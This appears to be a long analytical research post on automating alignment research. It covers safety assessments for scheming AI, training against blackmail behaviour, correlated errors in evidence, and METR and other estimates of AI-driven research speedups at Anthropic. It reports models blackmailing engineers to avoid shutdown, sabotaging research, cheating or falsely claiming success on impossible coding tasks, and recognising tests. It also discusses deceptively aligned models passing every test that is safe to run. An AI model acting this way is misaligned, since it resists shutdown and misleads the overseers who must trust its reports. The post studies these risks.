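Someone eventually has to judge whether the model is safe to use, a judgement Bowkis and colleagues call an *overall safety assessment*. It estimates the probability that the next generation of AI agent is not *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The assessment can be a formal document or one person's opinion. It justifies deployment only if the estimated risk is low and the estimates are calibrated, so that about one in a hundred models with an estimated risk of 1% are scheming. If the new agent will do alignment research, the assessment must also cover whether people can judge that research well enough to assess the agent that follows it.

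A scheming agent could sabotage this process. Researchers could also fail to find a way to align the next model, but they would at least know they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both cases aside and argue that, even without scheming, people and agents could produce a convincing but mistaken assessment.

The argument rests on *hard-to-supervise tasks*, the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers does not help much if they all share a blind spot, and an agent trained on their ratings will learn to make the mistakes they approve of. Any overall safety assessment involves at least two such tasks. Researchers have to infer from proxies how a model will behave when it matters, and combine many pieces of evidence whose errors may be related.

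### What a good score is evidence of

An experiment at Anthropic shows how far a proxy can diverge from what it is meant to measure. In 2025, the company found that models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They used three tests to measure how often the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

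Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI system resisting similar temptations. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI system also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%. But training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it removes little of the misalignment and makes it harder to detect.

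Another set of examples worked better. In these conversations, Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma but doesn't face one itself. Training on them lowered the rate on the three tests by about as much as training on the largest set of test-like scenarios, using less than a twentieth as much text, and the resulting model also did better in the broader audit. A team that looked only at the three test scores would have had no reason to prefer this model.

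The audit is also a proxy, as Anthropic says of Petri, the audit that Chen and colleagues used. Anthropic adds that the study by Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Kutasov and colleagues say their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take harmful actions on its own. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice conversations show that some training does generalise, but researchers have to test this separately for each method.

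Chen and colleagues respond to the argument about hard-to-supervise tasks by pointing out that their study used a benchmark, rather than a fallible person, to decide whether a fix worked. This protects against an agent that writes a persuasive paper about a useless method, but people still have to judge what a better score implies about a model in use.

### Ten papers and one shared assumption

People can combine results badly even if each one is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes ten papers, each with evidence that the agent's successor is not scheming. All ten might assume the same theory of how models acquire their characters. If that theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading.

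Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that the new model is scheming, so the odds are 1 to 9. Ten papers each report a favourable result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, each one halves the odds of scheming. Together they divide the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which leaves about 1 to 9,200.

Now suppose the papers share an assumption that has a 90% chance of being true. If it is false, a scheming model is just as likely to produce the favourable results as a safe one, so the papers are no evidence at all. The ten papers then multiply the odds of scheming by

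0.9 × (1/1,024) + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

The odds become about 1 to 89. The model is about a hundred times more likely to be scheming than the researchers would think if they treated the papers as independent. The table compares this case with some others.

| Evidence | Probability that the model is scheming |
|---|---|
| No papers | 10% |
| Ten independent papers | 0.01% |
| Ten papers that share one assumption, 90% likely to be true | 1.1% |
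| A hundred papers that share that assumption | 1.1% |
| Five papers on each of two unrelated assumptions, each 90% likely to be true | 0.18% |
| Ten papers that share one assumption, 99% likely to be true | 0.12% |

Another 90 papers of the same kind would reduce the risk very little, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the assumption they share. Testing that assumption until the researchers are 99% sure of it reduces the risk about ninefold. Fast, cheap experiments therefore help most if someone first identifies the assumption behind the existing ones.

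Correlations between errors are harder to trace in real research than in this example. Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources: agents share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and research projects share methods and concepts. Papers can also be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent, so comparing every pair would not reveal all the dependence. The dependence can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every result based on the assumption that it could not would become unreliable at once.

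An agent could simplify the task by selecting a few key papers for people to base their assessment on. People would then have fewer connections to consider, but they would have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter most.

### Errors that reviewers miss

People make all of these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that the mistakes will be harder to catch in automated research, partly because developers train agents on human approval. Suppose an agent's reports contain 90 obvious errors and ten subtle ones, and reviewers catch only the obvious ones. If training removes every error that reviewers notice, the reviewers will find nothing wrong with the next batch of reports, although the ten subtle errors are still there. They may then trust the agent more and check its work less carefully.

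Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming under a filename containing the word "scheming", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. An experienced reviewer could easily fix this, but might never look at the filename. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from clues people don't see, so information could leak in ways a reviewer would not think to check.

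The volume of automated research makes both problems worse. Reviewers with a hundred reports will be under pressure to read them quickly, and a larger body of evidence can contain more complicated connections. Later, agents may rely on concepts that people cannot understand. They may also start designing the measures of alignment that other agents optimize for. A flaw in one measure would then affect all the research that uses it.

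Current models sometimes misreport their work on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests of their own models on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. These tests show that models produce misleading work, but not that reviewers would miss it, since anyone who knows a task is impossible can spot a false claim of success.

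The argument that automated errors are harder to catch than human ones is therefore mostly a prediction. Some features of automated research should make errors easier to find. A team can keep complete logs of what an agent did and easily repeat its experiments, which is rarely possible with a human colleague's work. Bowkis and colleagues propose a direct test in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a set of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

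### Three ways of evaluating research

Much of the interpretation in alignment research is easier than judging whether a model is safe overall. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, the main question is whether a measurement improved. In *normal science*, such as biology or physics, researchers ask whether an experiment was informative, whether an explanation fits the other data, and what it predicts. In *conceptual research*, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, no experiment or proof can settle the question in time, so researchers can only think and argue about it.

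This classification depends on how people can check an idea, not on how profound it is. Carlsmith does not count Einstein's theory of relativity as conceptual research, even though it was a great conceptual advance, because physicists could test it with mathematics and experiments.

The deception project includes all three. Finding out whether the honesty score rose is measurement, and explaining why it rose is normal science. Deciding whether the evidence justifies deploying a much more capable model is partly conceptual. Suppose measuring the scores took eight of the original 20 hours of interpretation, explaining them took six, and the safety judgement took six. If AI makes measurement ten times faster and explanation twice as fast, but does not help with the safety judgement, interpretation takes about ten hours, as in the example. The safety judgement then takes up about 60% of that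 time.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about measurement and normal science. Scientists have a good record of reaching agreement in fields where they can run experiments or check the mathematics. Experiments are unusually easy to run in alignment research, because researchers can observe and alter a model's internal workings and repeat tests at computer speed. These experiments also often need less computing power than those in capabilities research. Companies also have a commercial reason to solve the same evaluation problems in biology and other sciences, because they will want to automate those fields.

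But he also thinks companies might automate AI research first, and biology too late to help alignment researchers. He adds that mistakes in alignment research can be more serious, because a team that misses a critical flaw in a safety assessment might not get a second chance, while a capabilities team can try again after a failed training run.

Carlsmith worries most about conceptual research, where people have a much weaker record of settling disagreements. He thinks an overall safety assessment always involves some conceptual research, because someone has to combine very different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. But he is cautiously optimistic that researchers can build an AI system as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances. If so, the conceptual work might stay small enough for people to do most of it.

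### Tasks that are unsafe to verify

Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot rely on correcting a mistaken safety assessment later, because they might discover the mistake only after deploying a dangerous model. Scientists in other fields have often misjudged evidence and recovered. Most nineteenth-century physicists, for example, believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether, until experiments and Einstein's theory persuaded them otherwise.

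*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but a patient may die if it doesn't. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe but may not predict what happens in a person.

Capabilities researchers can often get fairly direct and fairly safe feedback. A company that wants an AI system to make money could first have it make imaginary investments, then real ones, and eventually let it try to raise the value of a whole business. Each step is riskier than the last, but the company could survive several failures and learn from them.

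Alignment researchers cannot deploy a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the model. They can safely ask people whether a piece of alignment research looks good, but an agent that optimises for their answers may produce research that only looks good. Griffin thinks this could make alignment research harder to automate than capabilities research, even if the alignment problem is solvable in principle.

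The argument's strength depends on how much researchers can learn from weaker systems. One reader replied to Griffin that AI progress has been rapid but continuous, with shorter and smaller steps between models. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, evidence about the old one should mostly apply to the new one, and some mistakes will show up while they are still harmless. Small steps are less reassuring about a deceptively aligned model, the most important case, because it could mislead researchers by passing every test that is safe to run.

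### Leike's optimism and a reply

*Alignment is not solved*, Leike's January 2026 essay, takes a more hopeful view of the evidence. In automated audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved much better than the Claude models released four months earlier, and Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, did better still. Models from OpenAI and Google also improved. Leike considered whether the models might just have learned to recognise tests. Anthropic had found a set of training data that made Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested, and removed it. The resulting model was less aware of tests and also less misaligned. If its good scores had come mainly from recognising tests, removing the data should have made them worse.

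Leike also reported that blackmail and similar behaviour had fallen to essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards, which he took as a sign that simple interventions work. In May, Kutasov and colleagues, including Leike, gave a less encouraging explanation for Sonnet 4.5's low rate. Anthropic had trained it on scenarios that resembled the tests, and it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Anthropic did not train Opus 4.5 on those scenarios, so its low rate is better evidence of a general improvement.

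Leike doesn't think these methods will be enough for superintelligence. He says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what current models produce. His team spent much of 2025 looking for ways to supervise hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress, for reasons it doesn't fully understand. He therefore wants to start with a human-level automated researcher, whose work people can still evaluate.

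A commenter on the essay questions whether they could evaluate it well enough. The commenter argues that individual scientists often judge badly, but science is reliable because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. A field that relies on one model, or a few closely related ones, loses much of this protection. It is also impractical for people to check every small judgement in an agent's work. And as models surpass human ability, they will have fewer human examples of good judgement to learn from.

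Leike answered that he shares the worry about correlated errors, but expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time and to correct shared errors when they find them. He also thinks most of the small judgements do not matter much.

That is probably true of most individual judgements, but a judgement that agents repeat in every experiment is an exception. If the scoring code in the deception project counts evasive answers as honest, and every agent copies that code, a minor decision affects all of the results. People could correct the error once they noticed it, but nobody can say in advance how many such errors they would notice.

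### Slow checks and skipped checks

Interpreting results can limit alignment research by taking a long time or by failing to catch errors. Amdahl's law describes only the first case. Under the law, a project is finished when people stop working on it, even if their conclusion is wrong.

Suppose the team in the 100-hour example stops interpreting its results and accepts whatever the benchmark shows. Each project then takes 23.25 hours instead of 33.25, and the measured speedup rises from 3.0 to 4.3. Suppose also that 90% of the team's conclusions are correct with interpretation and 50% without it.

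| In 1,000 hours of work | With interpretation | Without interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Projects finished | 30 | 43 |
| Correct conclusions | 27 | 21.5 |
| Wrong conclusions | 3 | 21.5 |

Without interpretation, the team finishes over 40% more projects but reaches about 20% fewer correct conclusions and about seven times as many wrong ones. The harm grows when later projects build on earlier ones. If a project relies on three earlier conclusions and their errors are independent, all three are correct 73% of the time with interpretation and 12.5% of the time without it.

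A slow check is easy to notice, because unread results pile up and people complain about the delay. The team can then hire more reviewers, run fewer experiments or postpone a release. An ineffective check causes no delay, so the team has no obvious reason to change anything.

Carlsmith suggests that automated research could continue while people evaluate the results and intervene only when they find a problem. This keeps checking from slowing every project, though some work is wasted when an early result turns out to be wrong. Deploying a model is different, because stopping afterwards may be too late. If reviewers have fallen behind by then, the company must either wait for them or deploy the model based on results that nobody has properly examined.

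A team could estimate how reliable its faster work is by thoroughly re-examining a random sample of its conclusions. This would expose errors that hurried reviewers missed. On a hard-to-supervise task, however, a second group of reviewers with the same blind spots could approve the same mistakes.

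## Measured speedups at AI companies and the part played by compute

If the slow parts of research limit its overall speed, a company whose AI writes almost all of its code should progress faster, but the speedup should be much smaller than the speedup in coding. Anthropic is a good test case because it has published figures on its code and let outsiders study its rate of progress. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. METR estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before.

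The gap between eight and two is in the predicted direction, but slow human judgement is only one possible cause. Much of the extra code may be worth little, and however fast researchers write code, they need compute (computing power) to run their experiments.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The estimate that the pace doubled comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks between August and October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams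 Building AI* (2026) that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR measured the pace of progress using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

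The result depends on how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. After weighing all its evidence, METR estimated a factor of about 2 and said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

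METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to its start in late 2025.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks that METR looked for.

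The blogger nostalgebraist responded to the assessment with a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread that began that year. OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company began training them to reason at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so the acceleration that METR measured could be the same one-off gain from reasoning training, arriving later. METR's public evidence does not rule this out. Future models may help settle the question, because a single improvement in training would leave progress at its new, steady pace, while AI that keeps getting better at research should make progress accelerate further.

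METR expects that it could. As Lorica reports, it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding too. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

This finding is compatible with a cap on the speedup, because a doubling is too small to reveal one. In the 100-hour example, the project went three times faster even though AI gave no help with choosing directions. A research process capped at a threefold speedup and one with no cap could both double their speed. An outsider would need to know how much each part of the work had sped up to tell them apart, and METR does not publish those figures. METR does report that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own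 to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

### Ideas and compute instead of code

Anthropic's staff describe the kind of shift that Amdahl's law predicts. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the debate over METR's findings, quotes one researcher as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Another said that people could "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. That sounds like the substitution Leike hoped for, in which researchers make many low-effort attempts instead of selecting ideas carefully, but it also uses more compute.

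In April 2026, Anthropic gave a similar account in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports its tests of the model. The company said that AI had accelerated its research by much less than a factor of two, and that the gains were "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment".

Anthropic's estimates then rose quickly. In August, it said in a public document that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models might already have crossed its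 early warning threshold, though METR agreed that their risk of catastrophe was low.

Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets it when it observes or expects capabilities to progress twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic seems to have crossed it already.

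By Anthropic's and METR's estimates, the speedup in progress therefore rose from well under twofold to about twofold within seven months. Researchers continued to name a shortage of ideas as a limit over the same period. AI may have become better at supplying ideas, or researchers may have made up for the shortage by testing more of them. The public evidence doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

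### What a fourfold gain means

Staff estimates of their own gains are much higher than METR's estimate for the company. In a March 2026 Anthropic survey, the median respondent estimated that AI raised their output fourfold. Cotra reports that informal estimates have since reached about twelvefold.

A fourfold productivity gain could mean several things, as Ryan Greenblatt explains in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. AI might be as useful as having every employee do everything four times faster, including thinking and sitting in meetings, which Greenblatt calls a *serial labour acceleration* of four. Or it might be as useful as having four times as many employees, which would help much less because people have to coordinate and many tasks must wait for earlier ones. An employee who reports a fourfold gain might also mean that last week's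 work would have taken four times as long without AI. That can exaggerate the benefit, since people do some tasks only because AI has made them easy.

Greenblatt guessed that the serial acceleration from Mythos Preview was about 1.55, and about 1.75 for research engineering alone. He had little confidence in either number, but thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4.

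People also judge their own speed poorly. In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with the tools explains part of this, and Anthropic's staff have far more experience with much better tools. But a May review by METR (2026) of an earlier Anthropic risk report found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

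### Eight times as much code

Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to avoid relying on surveys by using Anthropic's code output to estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output. He assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI, that AI helps only with coding, and that researchers divide their time sensibly.

Suppose that coding and other work are strict complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0. If coding became instantaneous, researchers could spend all their time on the other work and do twice as much of it. They would then need twice as much code, and any more would be useless. Under Kwa's assumptions, an eightfold increase in code therefore rules out strict complementarity.

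For other values of σ, he combined the CES formula with an equation for code output. If M is the increase in code output, g is how many times more code a researcher writes in an hour, and U is the uplift, then

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

With M at 8, each value of σ implies a particular coding speed and uplift.

| σ | Increase in code per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
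|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift barely depends on σ, whose value nobody knows. When σ is low, researchers move out of coding, so each remaining hour must produce far more code for the total to rise eightfold. When σ is high, they move into coding, and a smaller gain per hour is enough. These effects nearly cancel out, partly by luck. They cancel most closely when code output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

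Kwa infers from the same table that σ is at least 0.5. He thinks researchers write less than 23 times as much code per hour as before and still spend more than 17% of their time coding. Data on how Anthropic's researchers divide their time would narrow the range.

The case against strict complementarity depends on the assumption that coding took half of researchers' time. If it had taken seven-eighths, code output could have risen at most eightfold instead of twofold, and Anthropic's figure would be just possible. Seven-eighths is implausible for a researcher but less so for a software engineer, and Anthropic's figure includes everyone who contributes code.

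Kwa also tried a version in which AI helps more with low-stakes code than with the code that matters most, which lowered the uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66. Making the rest of a researcher's work just 1.3 times faster would raise his central figure from 2.83 to 3.22.

### Code that adds little research

Kwa discusses three reasons why a line of code written by AI may be worth less than one written by a person. One is that AI tends to write longer programs for the same job. In METR's trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines with AI as without it. After adjusting for this extra length using a middle value of 1.83, an eightfold increase in lines becomes a 4.4-fold increase in code. In the version of Kwa's model with two kinds of code, this lowers the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08.

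Researchers also write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one check. His model already allows for extra code to be less valuable, but the drop in value may be larger than he assumes.

Finally, researchers may spend more time coding than is good for their research, perhaps because working with AI is fun. If so, Kwa's method of inferring the value of code from its quantity would not hold, because it assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly.

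Kwa still thinks that the uplift from coding agents alone is probably above two, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. His colleague Nate Rush finds an uplift of two plausible but thinks that Kwa relies too much on a single metric. Rush argues that if AI writes 1.5 times as many lines for the same job, and about half of the code has very little value, useful output has risen only about 2.5-fold.

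If coding takes half of researchers' time and σ is 1, a 2.5-fold increase in code output gives an uplift of about 1.6. An increase of that size also weakens the case against strict complementarity. The case would fail completely if coding had taken 60% of researchers' time, because strict complementarity would then allow code output to rise by up to 2.5 times. Kwa's calculation is good evidence that extra coding has been useful to Anthropic, but much weaker evidence that coding can replace other kinds of research work.

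### Compute as an input

A team can respond to a shortage of judgement by moving people out of coding, but it cannot get more chips that way. Computing power can therefore limit research even when people adapt well to automation.

Whitfill and Wu estimated how well researchers can substitute for compute (σ), using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Using the total compute available for research, they found a σ of about 2.6, which means the two were good substitutes. When they instead measured compute relative to the amount needed to train a frontier model, σ was about 0, which means almost no substitution. The second measure makes sense if useful experiments must be almost as large as the newest models. In that case, a company that doubles its chips while its models double in size can't run any more experiments than before. Which estimate is right depends largely on how well small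 experiments predict what happens in large models.

The choice makes a very large difference. Suppose labour and compute start in balance, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 in the CES formula, and compute then stays fixed while AI multiplies research labour.

| σ between labour and compute | Speed of research with 10 times the labour | Speed of research with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
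| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| 2.6 | 5.1 | 41 |

At σ = 0.5, research would never go much more than twice as fast, no matter how much labour increased. This ceiling would remain even if AI did every component of research perfectly, because chips would still be in short supply.

The weights of 0.55 and 0.45 come from Greenblatt, who thinks that σ is close to 1, at least for increases of less than about thirtyfold. In his model,

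research progress = (labour acceleration)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

A fourfold labour acceleration therefore makes research about 2.15 times faster if compute stays the same. AI capabilities speed up less, because Greenblatt attributes only about two-thirds of their progress to research and the other third to larger training runs. Overall progress is then about 1.75 times faster (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3). Doubling the rate of overall progress would take a labour acceleration of about 5.3 times.

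Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents. He considers 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, and also the reverse. Doubling overall progress would take a 3.7-fold acceleration of labour in the first case and about a 21-fold acceleration in the second.

His guess of 1.55 for Mythos Preview implies that overall progress was only about 1.2 times faster. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so METR's estimate of 2 was a surprise. Either AI has helped researchers much more than he thought, or something else has also sped up progress.

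Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks that AI has helped researchers far more. She reasons backwards from the doubling, treating labour and compute as equally important. To double the pace of overall progress, AI would have to speed up research two- to threefold, which would require speeding up labour by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. She raises this to perhaps tenfold because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and each new advance takes more work. Her figure is close to the twelvefold gain that staff report, but this is weak support because such reports are so unreliable.

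A tenfold labour acceleration would be hard to reconcile with a strict bottleneck in human judgement. Under Amdahl's law, the work that AI does not speed up could have taken at most 10% of researchers' time before the speedup. If Cotra is right, judgement must have taken very little of that time, unless AI has started to speed it up or extra experiments have replaced much of it.

### Tadepalli's recalculation

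Cotra's estimate assumes that Anthropic did not increase its experiment compute faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the company had strong reason to accelerate that growth. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so each extra chip for experiments becomes more valuable.

In Greenblatt's formula, a company whose researchers become K times more productive does best to give them K times as much experiment compute, if the price of compute stays the same. Research then speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45, which is K. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of that gain and compute for 45%. Tadepalli splits METR's 80% in the same proportions, which reduces AI's share of the acceleration to 44% and leaves 36% for experiment compute and 20% for other causes.

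METR's finding about training compute does not conflict with this, because a company can increase training compute without increasing experiment compute, or the reverse. Training compute goes into the large runs that produce a new model, while experiment compute goes into testing ideas beforehand. METR also said it saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next year. According to Barlark, Tadepalli agrees, arguing that Anthropic can simply add more.

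His argument also greatly reduces the labour acceleration needed to explain METR's result. If AI and the compute it attracted together account for 80% of the extra pace, progress without the other causes would be 1.8 times as fast as before. By Greenblatt's formula, research would then have to be 2.2 times as fast. That would require a labour acceleration of about 4.2 if experiment compute had stayed on its old path, but only 2.2 if compute rose in step with labour. The lower figure is slightly below Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 and far below what staff report.

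Tadepalli's calculation is sensitive to the price of extra compute. Anthropic must buy more chips or divert them from training and serving customers, and both may become more expensive as it needs more. AI's share would return to 80% if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold each time the amount doubled. The share would also be higher if Anthropic had been slow to adjust, but it would reach 80% only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, which Tadepalli finds very hard to believe.

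The argument is about what Anthropic had an incentive to do. Figures on its experiment compute could show what it actually did.

Tadepalli and METR may also disagree less than their percentages suggest. If Anthropic added chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, one could credit the whole gain to AI, since none of it would have happened otherwise. But the more productive researchers would have achieved much less without the extra chips, which is what matters for the bottleneck argument. A regulator could therefore slow capabilities research by restricting compute for experiments, and Tadepalli thinks his result supports such rules.

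### Alignment teams

All these estimates describe capabilities research or a company's work as a whole. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and says the link to broader, real-world ability is uncertain. The index can rise twice as fast even if nobody gets faster at defining deceptive alignment or deciding whether a model is safe to deploy.

None of these measurements gives a separate figure for alignment teams. METR reports one pace for Anthropic's models, and the code count combines alignment researchers with everyone else who contributes code, including people who build products. Chen and colleagues compared automated researchers with human ideas on alignment tasks but did not measure how much AI speeds up an alignment team.

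Compute also makes it risky to apply a company-wide speedup figure to alignment. If AI makes capabilities experiments more valuable, a company has a reason to give them more chips, and alignment teams might have to compete for the rest. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three kinds of public measurement, one of which is how the company allocates compute.

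A controlled trial could measure the speedup of alignment research directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of a suitable method. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models and gave each person eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6, a 1.8x speedup.

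That result compares two AI models on a crisp engineering task, so it does not show how much either model helps compared with no AI. A similar trial could give participants the deception project and time how long they take to find a method that improves an honesty benchmark. But participants who skipped the interpretation would finish first, so the organisers would also have to check whose conclusions were correct.

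## Which alignment agendas are more exposed to the limit

A company-wide speedup is an average over teams that do very different work. Alignment research has several *agendas*, or lines of research with their own questions and methods. An agenda is more exposed to the limit if its researchers spend more of their time on the components that AI speeds up least. Two alignment teams that use the same model could therefore see very different speedups.

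### Training against measured failures

A project of this kind looks for training that reduces a known failure, such as sycophancy. Coding and experiments take most of the time, and benchmarks measure the result. The evidence of automation is stronger for this agenda than for any other, since the automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested reduced all ten failures they worked on.

People still choose which failure to study and how to measure it. Cotton-Barratt counts benchmark design as conceptual research, separate from the experiments that use the benchmarks, because progress on it is hard to verify. He also distinguishes alignment science from *direct alignment work*, the engineering job of making a particular system as aligned as possible. This job includes auditing training data and supervising a model during training, and AI systems could do much of it.

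But Cotton-Barratt warns that researchers could become better at training aligned systems than at measuring alignment. They might then get a worse model by optimising the best available measure than by following their best guess about how to train an aligned one. Automation makes this problem more pressing because AI agents optimise a measure much harder than people do.

### Dangerous-capability evaluations

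These evaluations test whether a model could do serious harm, for example by helping a novice make a weapon. Evaluators decide which abilities would make a threat real, build tasks that require those abilities, run the model on them, and judge what the scores imply about the actual risk.

*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* distinguishes *pipeline automation*, in which AI carries out a process that people designed, from *research automation*, in which AI also comes up with the ideas. Agents already do most of the work of running an existing set of tests on a new model, which is pipeline automation. Designing a new test falls under research automation, and models failed at it in METR's 2026 tests.

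A model's success at a dangerous task is much easier to interpret than its failure, because success shows that the model has the ability. After a failure, evaluators have to find out whether the model lacks the ability, their prompts failed to bring it out, or the model deliberately held back. RESI, a new institute for the formal foundations of AI safety, stresses that testing can find problems but cannot establish that whole classes of them are absent. A company that wants to release a model needs evidence that it lacks dangerous abilities, and this is the result that takes the most human judgement to establish.

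### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings. They might look for a pattern of activity that represents some concept, then strengthen or weaken it (*steering*) to see whether the model's behaviour changes. A program can often score the effects of steering, but explaining what a pattern represents takes more judgement. Africa puts training a standard interpretability tool with given settings in his most automatable category, and working out what the tool has found in the next one.

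Part of the field has moved towards work that is easier to check. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described how his team at Google DeepMind had turned away from completely reverse-engineering models and now prefers methods it can test on current models with objective proxy tasks. He drew on Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet's awareness of being tested, where simple steering was more effective than complex methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's account of the change, calls the new approach more promising.

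The change should also make interpretability easier to automate, because an agent can try hundreds of methods on a proxy task, while nobody has a way to score how completely a person understands a model. But people must still decide which proxy tasks are relevant to safety, and they may have to replace those tasks as models change.

Direct evidence of automation is limited. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes a system that would let experts in other fields ask why a model behaves as it does and then instruct it to correct specific faults. There is no working system yet, and the plan has eight open research questions. In the closest test so far, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent a question about personas. The agent did the engineering well but wrote a poor paper.

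### Model organisms

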